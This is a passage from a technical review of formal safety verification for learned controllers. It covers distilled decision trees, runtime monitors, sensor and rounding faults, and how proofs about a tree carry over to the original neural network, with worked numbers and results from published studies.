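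Proofs can treat approximation errors as disturbances too. The small example is itself an approximation of a system in which x changes at the rate x + u, with a new action every 0.1 seconds. The exact next state is

x′ = 1.1052x + 0.1052u

which differs from the approximation by at most 0.0052 under the two-leaf tree. This is slightly more than the 0.005 that the proof on [−0.95, 0.95] can tolerate, so the proof fails. Yet the exact system is safe from all of these states, because the error is largest near x = 0, where it does no harm. A single bound for all states ignores this. We could use a separate bound for each region, which takes more computation, or accept the smaller set [−0.8, 0.8], where the error is well within the limit.

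Even with a more accurate approximation, a proof covers the continuous system only if it accounts for the approximation error. Zhu and colleagues mention Runge-Kutta methods as a more precise alternative to their Euler steps, but Runge-Kutta steps also have error.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A controller can check the model during operation by comparing each new state with the model's prediction. In the small example, it could raise an alarm whenever the two differ by more than 0.005. If the true coefficient is 1.12, the difference is 0.02|x|, so the alarm goes off after any state with |x| above 0.25. Runs from 0.5 and 0.95 both trigger it on the first step. The first run is then at x = 0.46, where the tree can still bring the state back, but the second is at x = 0.964, where no available action can prevent the failure. The check therefore needs a fallback that still works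 when the model is wrong.

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues built such a check for a simulated car. The car follows lines and arcs between given points, and must stay within a tolerance of its path and meet speed limits at each point. The check uses two tests, one for whether the controller's decision is safe according to the model and one for whether the car's motion still agrees with the model. The car brakes if either test fails, but if the motion test fails, the full guarantee no longer applies.

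The next table shows how often the motion check failed with a one-metre tolerance. The automatic drivers used a standard controller that steers in proportion to the car's deviation from its path and to how fast that deviation changes.

| Course | Slower automatic driver | Faster automatic driver | Human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 8.2% | 14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns at low speed | 4.0% | 11% | 21.1% |
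| Wide curves at high speed | 66% | 66% | 48% |

The car never violated the safety property. But on the fast course, the automatically driven car's behavior departed from the model about two-thirds of the time, so the proof did not guarantee its safety there.

Bohrer and colleagues had to guide the proof tool by hand 279 times to prove safety and 589 times to prove that the car can always reach its next point. Both proofs apply to any car that fits the same model, whatever software drives it.

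A runtime check also has to finish in time. The monitor of Henzinger and colleagues observes the system at fixed intervals and checks a safety certificate along the current run. Its guarantee requires each check to finish within one interval and to cover the time the fail-safe needs plus two intervals. If a vehicle needs two seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds.

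### Starting states, horizon and control steps

A proof's starting set can exclude ordinary situations. The mountain-car proofs of König and colleagues cover every standard starting position, but only when the car starts at rest. They don't cover a car already rolling when the controller takes over, unless its position and speed occur on one of the covered runs.

The horizon matters for the same reason. The mountain-car proof ends when the car reaches the goal, so it doesn't show that the car stays there. The ten-step proofs for the cart and pole don't cover failures after the tenth step, and any proof about discrete steps can miss violations between them.

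### Measurement and perception

Most proofs for trees are about variables such as position and velocity. If a separate component extracts these variables from camera images, the proof does not cover that component. In toy Pong, for example, a component that places the ball 5 units too far left could make the paddle miss, even though the proof about the tree is correct.

A proof can allow for measurement errors if they have a known limit. Suppose the measured x may be off by up to E. The two-leaf tree can then choose the wrong action only when |x| is at most E, and after a wrong action the next state is at most 1.1E + 0.1 from zero. That distance stays within 0.95 if E is at most 0.77. The tolerance is unusually large because the tree uses only the sign of x. But a broken sensor's error may exceed any limit. If the sensor is stuck at 0.5, the tree always pushes left, and a run from 0 becomes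 unsafe at the eighth step.

*Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) tested verified neural controllers on a real one-tenth-scale racing car and found that sensor faults caused most of the problems. The car drives through a corridor with a right-angle turn, steering with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. In the proof's model, every beam returns the distance to the wall it hits. The verified property was that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, from any start in a 20-centimetre range.

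Some surfaces in the real corridor reflected the beams away, so the wall seemed to be missing. Ivanov and colleagues drove each of 12 controllers ten times with most of these surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. The table gives the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall. TD3, like DDPG, is a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
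|---|---|---|
| Two with a proof, trained with DDPG | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Five with a proof, trained with TD3 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With the surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in about 91% of runs with a proof and 90% without one, so having a proof made no visible difference. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to LiDAR faults they could not eliminate.

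The difficulty of the proof may have been more informative than its existence. The verifier had to divide the starting range into pieces of 0.2 centimetres for the two DDPG controllers, while 0.5 centimetres was enough for the TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues regard needing small pieces as a sign that a controller is sensitive to changes in its input. However, the two groups were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison cannot show whether sensitivity or the training algorithm explains the difference.

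The faults were reproducible in simulation. With five beams missing around the turn, one of the proven DDPG controllers was safe in only 24% of simulated runs, compared with 75% and 83% for two of the TD3 controllers. This suggests that the model used for verification should include the faults. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) learned a noise model from the real car's recordings. Simulated cars then crashed about as often as the real one, and in similar ways. The paper used this model to verify the car with an added component that filters the noise. Such a proof assumes that future noise will resemble the recordings, so a corridor with different surfaces may need new recordings.

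### Other tests on real robots

Two tests from 2026 had better results. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot that follows language instructions and has a verified shield. The robot never collided in 18 real runs with the shield, compared with collisions in 27.8% of runs without it. It completed its task in 61.1% of runs either way. The guarantee holds only if the safety sensors are properly calibrated. Seeing no collisions in 18 runs is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

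*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 trials with a wheeled robot in a laboratory that matched the simulation. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in the laboratory, but the safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. These results do not prove that the robot is safe in the real world, because a 99.2% safety rate leaves some unsafe behaviour.

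Both robots and the racing car used neural policies. In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran tree controllers on 14 physical cars to show that people can interpret them, not to test a safety proof. The evidence that verified trees keep their guarantees on real machines is therefore indirect.

### Rounding and compiled code

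Rounding matters more for trees than for most networks because a tree's output can jump at a threshold. *Float, double with ONNX* (2019) notes that the Python library scikit-learn stores a tree's inputs with about 7 digits but its thresholds with about 16. A state of 0.1 then becomes 0.1000000015, so it fails the test x ≤ 0.1, and the tree may choose the opposite action.

Converting a tree to another format can cause larger discrepancies. *Issues when switching to float*, from the ONNX documentation, gives an example deliberately built to fail, in which the converted tree's output differed from the original's by up to 191. The cause was lower precision in a scaling step before the tree. Restoring the original precision in that step reduced the largest difference to 0.00002.

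An engineer can guard against such errors by treating rounding as a small measurement error. The proof must then hold for either action near each threshold. In the small example, the allowance of 0.77 for measurement errors already covers rounding.

The verifier's own rounding can also affect the result. König and colleagues verified pairs of trees that choose the same actions but have different layouts. They proved an average of 63.5 steps for one layout and 64.1 for the other, and attributed the gap to rounding near the thresholds. Both sets of proofs are still valid, because the verifier rounds outwards.

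Even a verifier that rounds carefully may analyse different arithmetic from what the deployed policy runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a correct proof about a network's exact formula may therefore not hold for the deployed network. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and misbehave only on certain machines, and every verifier they tested missed this. The order of additions cannot affect a tree that only compares single variables with constants, because it involves no sums, but it can affect diagonal tests, linear formulas and ensembles. One possible remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit.

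Any later change to the policy also requires a new check. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) trains networks small enough for a microcontroller from the start, partly because compressing or distilling a network afterwards invalidates its statistical guarantees.

The compiler that turns the tree into machine code could also introduce an error. Bohrer and colleagues avoided this with VeriPhy, a tool that extends the proof to the machine code. VeriPhy's last step uses CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a correctness proof, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) reports that verified compilers have taken teams several years to develop. Its tool instead proves that a particular compiled safety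 monitor gives the same outputs as its specification.

A proof usually still depends on some parts that are trusted without being verified. *Synchronous Programming with Refinement Types* (2024) lists these for its verified robot program: the compiler, the software that runs the program, the messages between components, the low-level code for speed and heading, and the assumptions about the environment.

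### Stating the guarantee

The property itself may fail to express what people want. Bohrer and colleagues prove that their car follows its path, but this prevents collisions only if someone has chosen a path without obstacles. No verifier can detect such a mistake from the proof alone, so the people who will rely on a guarantee need to see the exact property and the conditions. A report could state them in one sentence:

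> If the environment follows [model] with disturbances of at most [bound], and [policy] receives [measurements] and runs with [arithmetic and code], then every run of the policy from [starting states] satisfies [property] for [horizon], [at control steps only, or at all times].

For the racing car, the measurements would have been "LiDAR distances without reflections", which would have told readers to check the corridor for shiny surfaces. For a mountain-car tree that König and colleagues repaired and proved safe, the sentence would read:

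> Every run of this tree from rest at a position between −0.6 and −0.4 reaches position 0.45 or beyond within 200 steps, assuming that the car follows the standard mountain-car equations with no disturbances, the tree receives the exact position and velocity, and the deployed code makes the same decisions as the verified tree. The proof checks this only at control steps.

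## What a proof about the tree says about the original network

A safety proof for a distilled tree covers every run of the tree. If an engineer deploys the original network instead, the proof does not apply, because the network may act differently in a state that matters for safety. To extend the proof to the network, the engineer needs a further fact linking the two policies.

### Neither proofs nor failures carry over

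Take the system x′ = 1.1x + 0.1u again, where runs start in [−0.95, 0.95] and a state is unsafe if |x| is above 1. The two-leaf tree keeps every run safe forever. Suppose the original network also outputs either −1 or +1, and matches the tree except when x is in (0.94, 0.95], where it outputs +1. That interval is 0.01 wide and the starting range is 1.9 wide, so the two policies agree on about 99.5% of starting states. But from x = 0.945, the network moves the state to 1.1395 in one step, which is unsafe.

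The disagreement is even harder to notice over whole runs. The tree moves x out of the interval within two steps, and no run enters the interval from outside. Over runs of 200 steps, the network would agree with the tree on about 99.996% of the states that the tree visits.

Failures do not necessarily carry over to the network either. When Z3 found a game of toy Pong that the distilled tree loses, Bastani and colleagues checked the original network and found that it did not have this flaw, but they noted that they had no way of knowing whether it had others. The repairs and proofs that followed were all for the tree, so they did not answer that question.

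Zhu and colleagues write that a safety proof for their program "does not automatically lift to a safety argument of the neural network", because the network may behave in ways the simpler program does not capture.

### Agreement on sampled states

High fidelity does support a weaker claim. If the tree and the network start from the same state, their runs are identical until the first disagreement. Over a horizon of n steps, therefore,

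P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + nε

where ε is the share of the tree's visited states on which the two policies choose different actions. A proof about the tree makes the first term on the right zero. In the example, ε is about 0.00004, so the network fails in at most 0.8% of 200-step runs. The true figure is 0.5%.

This bound is an average, like any failure rate from random tests, so a machine that always starts at 0.945 would still fail every time. Getting the bound below 1% for 200 steps also requires the policies to agree on at least 99.995% of visited states.

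Published fidelities can be much lower. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal studied five to seven simulated drones that search a grid for targets. Their trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of held-out decisions. Over 200 steps, nε is 4.2, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it is greater than 1.

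Farooq and Iqbal instead used simulation to link the trees to the original networks. A model checker calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees, against a limit of 1%. In simulated runs, the original networks came within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated probabilities. This is reasonable evidence that the networks also stay below 1%, but it comes from simulating the networks and doesn't depend on the trees.

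The result for the trees is not a strict bound either, because the model describes each drone's neighbours by statistics from 1,000 simulated runs. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that errors in these statistics could add up to 1.68 percentage points for seven drones. That is already above the 1% limit, although they describe the total as well below it.

### A guaranteed limit on the difference

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) computes the largest difference between a network and a trusted baseline policy over a whole region of states, whereas fidelity measures how often two policies differ. The method represents each ReLU neuron's two cases with a yes-or-no variable, and an optimiser finds the largest difference. If the baseline provably tolerates a disturbance of that size, the network is stable too. The paper's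 baseline is a model predictive controller, but the argument would also work for a surrogate.

In the small example, an error of e in the action shifts the next state by 0.1e. When runs start in [−0.8, 0.8], the two-leaf tree remains safe under shifts of up to 0.02, so a network whose output never differs from the tree's by more than 0.2 would also be safe.

However, a network that outputs a continuous action cannot come that close. The tree's action jumps from +1 to −1 at x = 0, while the network's output must pass through every value in between, so the two must differ by at least 1 somewhere near zero. This link suits surrogates without jumps, such as the formula u = −2x, which keeps |x| at or below 1 even when the action is off by up to 1.

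Even then, the test can reject a good network. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021), which also computes the largest error exactly, points out that a large error prevents convergence only if it occurs at a particularly bad state.

### Converting the network into an identical tree

If the tree and the network choose the same action in every state, any property that holds for one also holds for the other. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network has such a tree, with diagonal tests and a linear formula in each leaf.

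The difficulty is the tree's size. In the construction from *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023), each neuron adds one level to the tree, so n neurons can produce 2ⁿ leaves. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, use the same fact in reverse to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves using M neurons.

Many of these leaves may be unnecessary, because no state can reach them. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build only the branches that some state can reach. They call the results soft decision trees, but each test has a definite yes-or-no answer. Their example is a network with one hidden neuron, z = max(0, x), that scores three actions 0.001, 0 and z and takes the one with the highest score:

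1. The neuron can be inactive or active, so the tree first tests whether x ≤ 0.
2. If x ≤ 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. The first action always wins, so this branch ends in a leaf.
3. If x > 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and x. The first or the third action can win, so the tree tests whether x ≤ 0.001, and each answer leads to a leaf.

With more neurons, the algorithm goes through them layer by layer. At each node, it solves linear programs to check whether a neuron can still be in either case, and it adds a test only if both are possible.

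Chang and colleagues proved that the size of the tree is polynomial in the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs and layers. One of their networks for the mountain car has two inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three actions. Splitting on every neuron could give 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, but their bound is about 2.2 million nodes. For the cart and pole, which has four inputs and two actions, the bound with the same hidden layers would be nearly 7 billion nodes.

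The actual trees must have been far smaller than that, because every conversion took less than a minute. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for the mountain car over 200 steps, and up to twice as fast for the cart and pole over 25 steps. Chang and colleagues suggest verifying the tree and running the network.

These speed-ups come from running the same general-purpose solver on the tree and the network; the experiments did not include specialised network verifiers. Checking the trees was still slow. When the solver received all the steps in a single formula, even a three-leaf tree for the mountain car took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) for horizons beyond 64 steps. The equivalent network, which has a single hidden neuron, exceeded that time for horizons beyond 38 steps.

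A conversion can also be exact in only part of the state space. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) keeps the tree small by building branches only for combinations of active neurons that appear in data. Such a tree can match the network exactly for those combinations but have no branch for a rare state. An engineer should therefore check that the conversion covered every state before relying on a proof about the converted tree.

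### Reusing the tree's invariant

The tree's inductive invariant φ can be more useful than the tree itself. To prove the network N safe for unlimited time, we only have to show that it never leaves φ:

for every state s in φ, f(s, N(s)) is also in φ

This question concerns only one step, so answering it doesn't require following sets of states over a long run. The network doesn't have to resemble the tree at all.

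In the example, φ is [−0.95, 0.95]. The next state 1.1x + 0.1u must not exceed 0.95, so the condition is

u ≤ 9.5 − 11x

Since u is never above 1, the condition u ≤ 9.5 − 11x restricts the action only for x between 0.773 and 0.95. The mirror condition, u ≥ −9.5 − 11x, restricts it only for x between −0.95 and −0.773. Between −0.773 and 0.773, any action satisfies both conditions. The flawed network fails this check at x = 0.945, where the action may be at most −0.895 but the network outputs +1.

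Now consider a network with two neurons:

u = 1 − max(0, 2x + 1) + max(0, 2x − 1)

This network takes the same actions as the three-leaf tree that brings the state to rest at zero: −2x when x is between −0.5 and 0.5, −1 above that range and +1 below it. Because it is continuous, it cannot reproduce the two-leaf tree's jump, and it agrees with that tree on only 47% of starting states. It still passes the check and is provably safe, because it outputs −1 for every x from 0.773 to 0.95, where the upper limit on u is never below −0.95, and the same holds with opposite signs for negative x. The rate of agreement with the tree therefore doesn't establish whether a network is safe, since a network that agrees on 99.5% of starting states can be unsafe.

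If the check fails, the network may still be safe. It might leave φ for a few steps without reaching an unsafe state, or fail the condition only in states that its runs never visit.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) presents a general version of this check. It starts from a control envelope, a rule that permits one or more actions in each state and comes with a safety proof and an invariant. A network verifier then checks that the network's action is permitted in every state of the invariant. If so, the envelope's guarantee also holds for the network, including between control steps. The paper's envelopes came from control theory rather than distilled trees, but the invariant of a tree or program could serve the same purpose.

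They applied the method to eight networks, each with 270 ReLU neurons, that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. For cases where the other aircraft flies level, two networks passed, in about 20 minutes each. The check left out the advisory that there is no conflict. The other six networks failed, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples. In one case, the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend, which led to a near collision six seconds later.

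In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used the same check on two networks that drive a car behind another one. They trained the first in a standard highway simulator, where cars ahead rarely brake hard, and made hard braking common when training the second. Neither network passed the check, although the second had no crashes in 1,000 test runs behind a braking car.

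| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions of counterexamples | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes reproduced, normal traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes reproduced, car ahead brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The counts do not show that the second network was worse, because its check covered more cars. A few of its crashes came from the simulator's coarse time steps, but almost all the others remained when Prebet and colleagues made the steps finer. The network had a perfect test record, but the tests had missed thousands of situations in which it causes a crash.

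A one-step check can still be too hard for a general-purpose solver. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) reports that checking the whole condition at once took more than an hour for every network larger than two layers of 56 neurons. The paper proposes splitting the check into parts.

### Which policy to deploy

One option is to deploy the tree and discard the network, so that the proof covers the policy that runs. In support of this, Bastani and colleagues suggest that networks outperform simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. If so, the network is no longer needed once it has been used to train the tree. Their tree for a simulated running robot achieved a reward of 4,014, only 4% less than the network's 4,189, but it had 9,757 nodes and they proved nothing about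 it. Chang and colleagues object that distilled policies typically perform worse than the original networks.

One option is to keep the network under a shield. Zhu and colleagues argue that safety may need only a simple program even when good performance needs a network. They cite earlier experiments in which a robot with a linear controller could stand up but not learn to walk efficiently. Prebet and colleagues' first car network crashed in 99.6% of runs when the car ahead braked hard. With a shield, it crashed in none, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. However, a shield needs a safe fallback action, and some systems have no obvious one.

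If the network is the policy that will run, it makes sense to verify it directly instead of verifying a copy. A successful proof removes the need for a shield, and a failed attempt can reveal dangerous behaviour that simulation missed. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues found network verifiers ineffective for proofs over unlimited time. Such proofs now exist, but Teuber and colleagues had verified no network larger than 270 neurons when they published. They think the main obstacle to further case studies is the shortage of networks that are actually safe.

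Verifiers for neural certificates are also improving. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) enclose a neural barrier function and its gradient between linear bounds, which lets them check larger networks than SMT solvers can. But these are control certificates, so they do not prove that a separately trained policy chooses the safe action.

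For a small control task where the tree earns nearly as much reward as the network, few options are better than deploying the tree. When the network performs much better, a shield is the more dependable choice today because it works even if the network has flaws. It is still worth checking the network against the shield's invariant. If the network passes, the shield will never have to intervene as long as the environment model holds. If it fails, the counterexamples show where to retrain it.

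### What the tree reveals about the inside of the network

A distilled tree describes what the network does, but not how it computes its decisions. Networks with completely different weights can compute the same function, and distillation could produce the same tree for all of them. Zhu and colleagues treat their pendulum program, which pushes against the lean, as an interpretation of the network. The program is a useful summary of the network's behaviour, but it doesn't identify the neurons or internal steps that produce the push.

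The variables in a tree's tests can also be misleading. In Farooq and Iqbal's trees, 18% of tests use the distance to the nearest target, more than any other feature. They designed this feature and 49 others because trees that used the raw observations matched the networks on only 78.2% of decisions. The designed features are enough to predict most of the networks' choices, but the networks themselves may not calculate the distance to the nearest target.

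An exact conversion reveals more because its tests come from the network's own neurons. Each path shows which neurons are active in a region and which linear formula the network applies there. This describes the computation accurately, but a tree with thousands of leaves may be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

A rule from a distilled tree can be a good hypothesis about the network. Suppose the tree always pushes left when the pole's angle is below −0.05. A network verifier can check whether the network also pushes left in every such state within given limits. If it does, the rule is proven for the network in that region, although the proof does not explain how the network computes the action.
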